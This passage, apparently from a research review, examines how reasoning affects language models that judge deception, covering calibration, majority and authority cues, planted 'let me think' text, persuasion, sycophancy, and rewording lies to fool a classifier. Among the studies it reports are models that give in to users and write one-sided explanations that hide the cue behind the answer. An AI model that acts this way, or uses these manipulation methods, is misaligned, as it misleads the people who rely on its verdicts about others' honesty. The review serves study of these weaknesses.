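| Also without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6 | 0.109 | 50.0 | 0.262 |
| Only the steps that support the answer, and no final assessment | 73.1 | 0.161 | 50.0 | 0.341 |
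| No reasoning | 69.7 | 0.150 | 45.7 | 0.359 |

Accuracy barely changed with which parts of the chain remained, but calibration changed more. With only the steps that supported its answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. It seems to have judged how doubtful its answer was from the alternatives it had considered and rejected. Explicit reasoning about its own confidence contributed much less to calibration.

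This fits the account of sharpening, since a one-sided chain omits the other answers the model might have reached. It is also a reason to worry about prompts like the one Velutharambath's team used, which encouraged a one-sided chain by telling the judge to look for signs of deception.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have the same benefit. When Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at successive points in their reasoning, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain grew, but on NonambigQA the ordinary models had their best Brier scores before any reasoning and were worse by the end. Including three examples of slow thinking in the prompt improved the ordinary models considerably; GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA, for instance, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning models' chains to make them continue brought no reliable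 further gain.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found less overconfidence with longer reasoning, on problems with many correct answers. Models had to list every workable course timetable, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target, and then state their confidence. The researchers compared that confidence with the share of solutions found. Short chains of reasoning produced calibration errors above 78% in all three model families. Reasoning models' errors were at least 18% lower, but still above 56% for the open models.

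In these experiments, longer reasoning chains were associated with lower confidence. Difficulty may partly explain this correlation, since a hard problem can both lengthen the reasoning and lower the confidence. A longer search can also make a list of solutions more complete, whereas a judge of deception chooses between two answers and may find nothing more by searching longer.

Guan and colleagues' results with repeated runs are easier to apply to a judge of lies. They ran Qwen3-8B 32 times on each problem, and calibration improved only when the method used the disagreement between runs. Pooling all the answers and weighting confidence by how often each answer appeared cut the calibration error on timetables from 77% to 64%. Taking the single run with the median confidence raised the error to 81%.

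### Overconfidence that grows with the budget

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning. They summarise their results by saying that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The effect depended on the questions:

- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%.
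- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, accuracy rose slightly and the calibration error rose by much more.

The worst results came from questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of effort. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort, and Claude's by 2. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. But this selection excludes the questions that further reasoning corrected. A model whose confidence rose equally on every question would show the same increase, even if its overall calibration improved.

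Mei and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it how likely the answer was to be right. Asking neutrally slightly worsened calibration on average, while asking the model to find flaws improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, whereas Claude became more overconfident. A second look therefore seems to help only some models, and mainly when the prompt asks for flaws.

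Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the most negative conclusion. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and had it guess the confidence level, from low to very high, that IPCC experts had assigned to each. As the reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

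Here "confidence" means the experts' confidence, which the model overestimated, rather than the model's confidence in its own answer, which it never reported. In the terms used for judges of lies, this resembles a shift in the criterion more than a failure of calibration, because the model became more likely to choose the stronger labels.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the initial gain could easily be chance. The later fall is less likely to be chance, but the recovery is inconsistent with a steady decline as reasoning gets longer.

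Letting the related model Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that these models lack information more than reasoning. That is plausible, but the IPCC's published reports print the confidence label right after each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

### What could reconcile the results

The four sets of calibration results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different amounts of reasoning and measure different things.

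| Work | What longer reasoning was compared with | What the confidence was about | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, usually by a separate model | The model's own answer | Better calibration in 33 of 36 combinations |
| Guan and colleagues | Short chains, usually by a separate model | Completeness of the model's list | Less overconfidence |
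| Mei and colleagues | Less reasoning by the same reasoning model | The model's own answer | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Lacombe and colleagues | A smaller budget or none, same model | The experts' confidence | Guesses too high |

The effect of longer reasoning on overconfidence depends partly on whether the question can be answered by reasoning. Suppose longer reasoning raises stated confidence from 85% to 90% on every kind of question. If accuracy rises from 60% to 71%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 19. If accuracy rises only from 35% to 36%, the gap grows from 50 points to 54. Mei's results on GPQA and SimpleQA follow this pattern.

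It can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on trivia questions where reasoning added little accuracy. The kind of reasoning may explain this. A chain that considers alternatives gives a model information about its own uncertainty that a one-sided chain does not. Once the model has considered them, further reasoning may mostly repeat the case for the answer it has chosen. That would also explain why adding "Wait" brought no reliable gain. This idea would account for both the improvement that Yoon's team found and the deterioration on SimpleQA, but no experiment here tested it directly.

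Measured confidence also depends on how researchers elicit it. Wang and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible scores after the model had finished reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues had the model state its confidence in words. A model could put nearly all its probability on the word "lie" after a long chain of reasoning and still write that it is only 65% sure. The same model can therefore produce both sharpened probabilities and well-calibrated statements, and anyone deciding how far to trust a verdict should check which of the two is being reported.

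### From trivia to lies

None of these experiments had a model judge deception, so applying their results to deception is partly guesswork. Hotel reviews and strangers' stories seem closer to SimpleQA than to GPQA, because the judge usually can't work out the answer from the text. Longer reasoning would then be more likely to raise confidence than accuracy. A complete record of votes and actions in a game like Avalon gives the judge more evidence to reason from, so longer reasoning might raise both.

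Calibration is also a bigger problem for a judge of lies than for a model answering easy exam questions, where high accuracy can hide overconfidence. The reasoning models in Barkett's hotel-review experiment were right 63.4% of the time on average. If such a judge stated 90% confidence in every verdict, a typical level in the results from Mei's team, its calibration error would be about 0.27 and its Brier score about 0.30. Stating 50% every time would lower these to about 0.13 and 0.25.

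A judge that is well calibrated on a balanced test can be badly overconfident in use. Suppose its accusations at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time when half the statements are lies. If only 5% are lies, as in the earlier screening example, the odds that an accusation is right fall from 4:1 to 4:19, or about 17%. More reasoning about the text can't correct this, because how common lies are can't be determined from the text.

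### How people respond to confident accusations

Overconfidence does the most damage when people believe it. Loconte and colleagues tested a fictitious lie-detecting AI by having each participant judge ten accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. A slider showed the AI's verdict and its confidence, and participants answered on an identical slider. The predictions shown were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

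Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Their answers averaged 19.4 points higher than the AI's when it predicted a lie, and 5.3 points lower when it predicted the truth. When the AI predicted a lie, the gap grew as its confidence increased. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, and suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation.

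The scale could produce much of this pattern. A participant who ignored the AI and always answered 50 would be 5 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45, but 45 points away from a confident one at 5. A growing distance therefore doesn't show that confident accusations were less persuasive than hesitant ones. The difference between accusations and predictions of honesty is better evidence of reluctance to accuse. Confident predictions of honesty were just as close to the other end of the scale, but the distance between people's answers and predictions of honesty did not vary significantly with the AI's confidence.

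Participants also took the accusations into account. The AI's predictions averaged about 25 for lies and 75 for truths, so participants' answers must have averaged roughly 45 and 70. In the group with the 54% model, the averages were about 47 and 67, so even predictions little better than chance moved people's answers by about 20 points.

The experimenters had assigned confidence levels at random, so the AI's confident predictions were right no more often than its hesitant ones. It was reasonable to disregard its confidence, as it would be with a judge whose certainty comes from sharpening. But when the AI was accurate, disregarding its verdicts made people worse at telling true accounts from lies. The chance that a random true account would score as more honest than a random lie was 0.90 for the 89% model alone, but 0.76 for the people who used it. With the 54% model, the difference between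 people (0.57) and the model alone (0.54) was not significant.

People may be less cautious when they ask for the AI's opinion. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk's team in which participants who chose to see an algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw them automatically. Participants in Loconte's own experiment saw a verdict and a confidence level but no reasons. A reasoning model can also explain at length why it thinks the speaker is lying, which might make its accusations more persuasive or make their weak points easier to notice.

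## How easily misleading cues and arguments sway a reasoning judge

A judge often receives other people's opinions of a statement along with the statement itself. A client may insist that the witness is honest, someone may have noted in the file that three colleagues believed the story, or a lawyer may argue that it can't be true. A good judge weighs the remarks that carry evidence and ignores the rest. Reasoning could help a model notice that a remark proves nothing, but it could also give the remark more chances to influence the verdict.

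In most experiments on this question, the models decide which of two answers is better or which quiz option is right. Only the last two experiments described here, on disputed verdicts and altered statements, concern deception.

### Majorities, experts and other empty cues

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family with thinking switched on and off. The models had to choose the better of two answers on RewardBench. For the four-billion-parameter model, the researchers also added cues to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, or a remark that its author volunteers at an animal shelter. They measured consistency, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same despite the cue. The last two columns show how many points thinking added in different parts of the benchmark.

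| Cue | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain on mathematics and code | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers reversed | 83.4 | 91.3 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
| Majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 | 10.1 | −0.6 |
| Author's social group | 87.8 | 93.2 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| Irrelevant remark | 89.2 | 93.8 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 | 6.8 | 12.4 |

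Thinking made the model's judgments more consistent on average for every cue. For five of the six cues, though, most of the gain came from mathematics and code, where thinking also raised accuracy from 77% to 96%. A judge that has worked out which program runs correctly has little reason to rely on what 90% of people prefer. With named authors as the cue, thinking made the model slightly less consistent on ordinary and difficult chat answers.

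Consistency is an imperfect measure of manipulability because verdicts also vary by chance. Suppose a judge answers "lie" in 60% of its runs on a statement. Two runs will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the verdicts will differ 48% of the time even if the cue has no effect. A fair test would subtract the changes that occur when the prompt stays the same. Jayarao and colleagues let the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run but published no such baseline.

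Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, used cues that supported a wrong answer, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model followed them. They compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its direct model V3. They also compared Llama 3.3 with R1-70b, a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason. GPT-4o was a third direct model. The models judged pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference and answered factual questions with ten options each.

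By their paper's own numbers, a false claim about the majority swayed reasoning models less than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the paper describes reasoning models as tending to be more vulnerable to majority opinion. Averaged over four preference datasets, the claim lowered accuracy by 20.5 points for R1 and 32.5 for V3, and by 27.8 for R1-70b and 36.5 for Llama 3.3. The reasoning models were still easy to sway. GPT-4o lost only 7.3 points without any reasoning, so other differences in training may matter more.

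Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. The tests in which an authority endorsed a wrong answer suggest why. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the researchers added the endorsement.

| Subject | R1, before | R1, after | V3, before | V3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94 | 91 | 60 | 33 |
| Chemistry | 91 | 78 | 51 | 20 |
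| History | 69 | 52 | 67 | 49 |
| Psychology | 82 | 70 | 78 | 66 |

R1 resisted the authority much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where it was also far more accurate to begin with. In history and psychology, where the two models started at about the same level, they lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy. Reasoning seems to have protected R1 by helping it find the right answer, and there is little sign that it made R1 less likely to defer to authority. Judging a stranger's story is probably more like answering the history questions, since reasoning has rarely made models better at detecting lies.

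These figures are noisy. R1-70b answered 37% of the mathematics questions correctly without a cue in one experiment and 57% in another. Authority cues lowered its accuracy by 19.8 points on average, compared with 13.8 for Llama 3.3, so the protection was not general even on factual questions.

Distractions affected the reasoning models less. On one preference dataset, the researchers attached an irrelevant sentence to the better answer, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". V3's score fell by 30 points and Llama 3.3's by 20, compared with 12 for R1 and 4 for R1-70b.

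The researchers also tried to reduce the effect of majority opinion by changing the instructions. On one preference dataset, R1 was right 50% of the time when shown the false majority claim. A general instruction to check its reasoning for bias raised this to 57%, a warning about specific biases to 68%, and five worked examples to 75%. On chemistry questions, the general instruction did best, raising accuracy from 81% to 92%. Telling a judge to reflect may be enough when it can work out the answer, but otherwise naming what it should ignore seems to help more.

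### Text that looks like reasoning

R1, R1-70b and V3 tended to choose whichever answer came second. Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn this from their training texts, in which long reasoning usually leads to the right conclusion. A model might then treat the first answer as an early attempt and the second as the result of more thought. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models chose the second answer even more often.

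This is weak evidence of a flaw peculiar to reasoning models, because V3 showed the strongest preference for the second answer. Averaged over the four collections, V3 was right 89% of the time when the better answer came second and 54.5% when it came first, compared with 81% and 70% for R1. The preference may come from training data that the DeepSeek models share, whether or not they write out their reasoning.

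The follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 models with two kinds of planted text. Some prompts had a short phrase such as "Let me think" between the answers, with the wrong answer always second. Others ended with an argument for the wrong answer. These arguments ranged from a single sentence to several steps of reasoning.

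The short phrases lowered accuracy on preferences by 10 to 15 points in the most vulnerable cases, and accuracy on facts usually by 2 to 9 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65% on preferences. Direct models kept their original verdicts about 10 points more often than reasoning models. With planted arguments, reasoning models were steadier on facts, while direct models were steadier on preferences.

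The researchers read chains of thought from R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to see how planted text influences a verdict. The models often repeated planted phrases such as "Many experts believe A is better" and built on them. This repetition could plausibly make reasoning harmful. A direct judge sees the planted claim only once, but a reasoning judge that repeats it bases its verdict on two copies, the second of which reads like the model's own conclusion.

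The examples show that this can happen, but not that it explains the difference between the two kinds of model. The study did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Some of the difference may be random variation, since a reasoning model can write a different chain of reasoning each time. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model ended up about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B but changed its verdict roughly 15 points more often. This could happen if many of the extra changes cancelled out.

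Chance can't explain the largest effect, however. When the planted argument was a brief endorsement of the wrong answer, reasoning models kept only 40% of their original verdicts on preferences. With two options, a judge that ignored the cue would agree with itself at least half the time, because p² + (1 − p)² is never below 0.5, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. But Wang and colleagues' example of such an endorsement, "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited", hardly looks like reasoning. More elaborate imitations of second thoughts left 60% of verdicts unchanged. The models may have been responding more to the claimed experts than to the appearance of reasoning.

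### Resisting a false argument

Unlike a planted phrase, an argument gives the judge a reason, good or bad, to change its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another. For questions with a known answer, they counted only cases in which the listening model was right at first and the other model then argued for a particular wrong option.

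Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, could answer with thinking on or off. Turning thinking on lowered their chance of adopting the wrong answer by an average of 3.4 percentage points when they saw only the persuader's finished message, and by 10.4 points when they also saw the persuader's chain of thought. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step helped only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models learn a stronger form of reasoning in training than such a prompt can produce. Both reasoning and ordinary models were easier to persuade on questions of opinion, which have no right answer to recall.

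The quality of the argument mattered less than one would hope. In a separate test, persuasion succeeded 46.3% of the time without the persuader's chain of thought and 65.8% with it. The researchers then replaced the chain with other text of the same length:

- Meaningless padding gave a success rate of 62.3%.
- Random tokens gave 61.6%.
- A single concluding sentence, repeated over and over, gave 70.9%.

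A different model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, perhaps because it contradicted the persuader's conclusion. The content therefore had some influence on the listening models, but length accounted for most of the persuasive effect. A liar might also be more persuasive with a longer story, although Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

This design can't distinguish a discerning judge from a stubborn one. The listener always began with the right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Lawyers and investigators also offer sound arguments, for instance that a receipt contradicts an alibi, and a judge should accept those.

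Signal detection theory can also distinguish a judge that is harder to persuade from one that is better at telling sound arguments from false ones. Let H be the share of sound arguments that change a wrong verdict, and F the share of false arguments that change a right one. Suppose a judge starts with H = 0.60 and F = 0.30, which gives d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.78, and thinking lowers F to 0.20. If H also falls to 0.47, d′ barely changes, and the judge has only become harder to persuade with either kind of argument. If H stays at 0.60, d′ rises to about 1.1, and the judge has become better at telling them apart.

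Zhao and colleagues measured F but not H. One of their remedies, a prompt that tells the model to look for unsupported claims in the messages it receives, made false persuasion less successful, but they warn that it can also prevent useful changes to the model's answers.

### Two advocates and one judge

Courts deal with persuasion by hearing both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this arrangement with 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The human judges in each case had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups, most of them in pairs that differed in how much they reasoned, decided who should win.

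Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials. Since each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge that looked only at the merits would let each win about half the time, giving a p of 0. A p of 0.25 means that one advocate won 75% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 between judges. When the advocates differed most in skill, the better one won up to 90% of the time.

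More reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. It lowered p in five of six comparisons among the large closed models, but several smaller and open models became more persuadable. The only statistically significant difference was for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, which was more persuadable when it reasoned more.

A low p can mean that the judge has formed its own view of the case, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and so decides almost at random. Suttle and Lillis therefore added two tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they gave the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached by itself. The table shows four of the pairs, with figures in percentages.

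| Judge | Wins by the more successful advocate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 60.7 | 18.1 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller budget | 61.7 | 16.4 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 59.5 | 17.2 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 61.3 | 13.8 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 66.8 | 25.9 | 93 |
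| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 64.3 | 19.8 | 81 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 63.5 | 31.0 | 70 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal effort | 58.0 | 57.8 | 82 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano changed more than half of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and a one-sided argument usually changed its verdict, even though it appears to be the least persuadable judge in the first column. With more reasoning, its verdicts depended less on order and more on who was arguing. That looks like an improvement, even though its persuadability went up.

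The other models show no such improvement. In seven of the ten pairs, the version that reasoned more was slightly more sensitive to order. On average, excluding GPT-5-nano, reversing the order changed that version's verdict about three percentage points more often. In Jayarao's result, by contrast, thinking made a small Qwen 3 model much less sensitive to order, mainly on mathematics and code. A case that divided the appeal court may not have an answer that a judge can work out in the same way.

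When given one-sided arguments, the version that reasoned more changed its answer less often in 19 of 30 comparisons, a result that could easily be due to chance. Large closed models generally changed their answers less often than small ones, so the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

The study measures how responsive judges are to persuasive advocates, not to sound arguments specifically, since an advocate might win because it found a better legal point or because it wrote more fluently. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered. In all eight tests that matched an advocate model against itself, the model won more often when it had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, although the gains were small.

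The format of the disagreement also strongly affected some judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget changed its verdict 11% of the time when the prompt contained only the facts and the opposing argument. It changed its verdict 55% of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier verdict, which made the argument read like a user's objection. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy because the argument was no stronger in the second case.

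### When the user already has an opinion

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy by giving six models about 3,000 questions with right answers and about as many without. Some prompts contained a user's guess ("I think the answer might be...") and others a suggestion from a Stanford professor. On the questions with right answers, the suggestion was always wrong. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step.

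The table shows how often a model abandoned an answer it had originally got right and adopted the suggested one, in percent.

| Model | User's guess, direct | User's guess, reasoning first | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
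| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, often by a large margin. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user's wrong guess twice as often when it reasoned. o3-mini reasons before it answers no matter what the prompt asks for, so its figures don't compare answers with and without reasoning.

Miah and colleagues tested two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as judges of deception, and reasoning first mostly failed to improve their accuracy. Prompting a judge to reason first might therefore make it harder to manipulate without making it better at detecting lies. However, reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones. A model can often recover the right answer to a quiz question by working through it again, but a judge usually can't do this with a stranger's story. All six models were also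 more sycophantic on questions without a right answer.

Feng and colleagues also divided each chain of thought from three open models into ten parts and used the model's internal activity to estimate, after each part, whether it favoured its original answer or the suggested one. They found that reasoning can create sycophancy as well as correct it. In some cases an initial leaning towards the suggestion faded, while in others the model began with its original answer and moved towards the suggestion as it wrote.

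Even before the models had written anything, they leaned less towards the suggestion when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction alone reduces sycophancy. The two cases are hard to compare, because a model about to answer directly is choosing between options, while a model about to reason is choosing the first word of an explanation.

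The written reasoning was a poor guide to how the suggestion had affected the answer. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. GPT-4o classified the errors in cases where a model gave in. On questions with right answers, the most common pattern was reasoning that supported a different answer, or no answer, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made an arithmetic mistake that favored the suggested answer or invented a fact. On questions of opinion, the model typically listed only the advantages of the suggested view.

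One-sided reasoning of this kind would be hard to spot in a model that judges deception. If an investigator mentions that a suspect seems dishonest, the model can list every vague phrase in the suspect's statement and omit the precise ones. Each observation may be accurate, and someone who saw only the finished explanation would not know that the investigator's remark had determined which observations it included.

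### Disputing a verdict about a lie

In Jittham's repeat of Barkett's hotel-review experiment, the user replied to every verdict, correct or not, that the model was wrong and the review was the opposite of what the model had said. The user gave no reason.

Jittham reports that reasoning gave models little protection against being swayed. The share of reviews judged honest rose by 11.3 percentage points for reasoning models and 11.0 for models that answered directly. Reasoning models gave up correct verdicts in 17.3% of all trials and direct models in 21.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

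Those last percentages make inaccurate models look better, because they have fewer correct verdicts to abandon. The reasoning models abandoned about 27% of their initially correct verdicts, and the direct models about 39%. The difference was large between R1 (31%) and V3 (53%), but o3 (24%) and GPT-4.1 (23%) were almost equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably answered without extended thinking, so the Anthropic pair can't resolve the disagreement between the other two pairs.

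The published figures also contradict one another. GPT-4.1 first judged 185 reviews honest and 15 deceptive, and reportedly reversed 31 of these verdicts under pressure. At most 15 of the reversals could have gone from "deceptive" to "honest", so at least 16 went the other way, and at most 92% of the reviews could have ended up judged honest, but Jittham reports 96.5%. Averaged over the six models, the reported reversals imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3.

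V3's results are also hard to explain, because it changed 53% of its correct verdicts but only about 13% of its wrong ones. That gap would require V3 to distinguish its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, yet its initial accuracy was 51.5%. These data are therefore weak evidence that reasoning and direct models drift equally, though the claim may be true.

One part of the experiment would be especially worth repeating. The user asked the model for three reasons for its verdict and three against, rather than disputing it, and then asked for a final judgment. This resembles the balanced prompt missing from the experiment by Velutharambath's team. Accuracy reportedly fell in all six models, by 3.5 points on average, and the share judged honest rose by about six points. But the models had already given a verdict, so even reliable figures would not show what balanced reasoning does when it comes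 first.

### Altered statements

The speaker can also influence the judge by rewording a statement without changing what it claims. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a language model could do this. The judge was a text classifier trained on true and invented stories about people's lives, and it was 78% accurate. The altered stories had to keep their original meaning, so any change in the verdict came from the wording alone.

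The language model, Llama 3.3, made lies pass as true in 90.6% of its attempts, compared with 52.7% for people. When the task was to make true stories look deceptive, people succeeded in 52.2% of cases and the model in 4.2%. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of what deception sounds like, even if they can't put it into words, whereas the model's changes made almost everything sound more truthful.

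They used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so the model's success was not limited to borderline cases. But they tested a single classifier, and the alterations may have exploited its weaknesses. The classifier also gave verdicts without reasoning, so the experiment leaves open whether a reasoning judge would have been harder to fool. A judge that checks a story against outside records should be harder to fool this way, because rewording the story doesn't change the records. But if a judge reasons only about the wording, it may be as easy to fool as the classifier, since the models that Miah and colleagues studied often cited detail as a sign of honesty and vagueness as a sign of lying.
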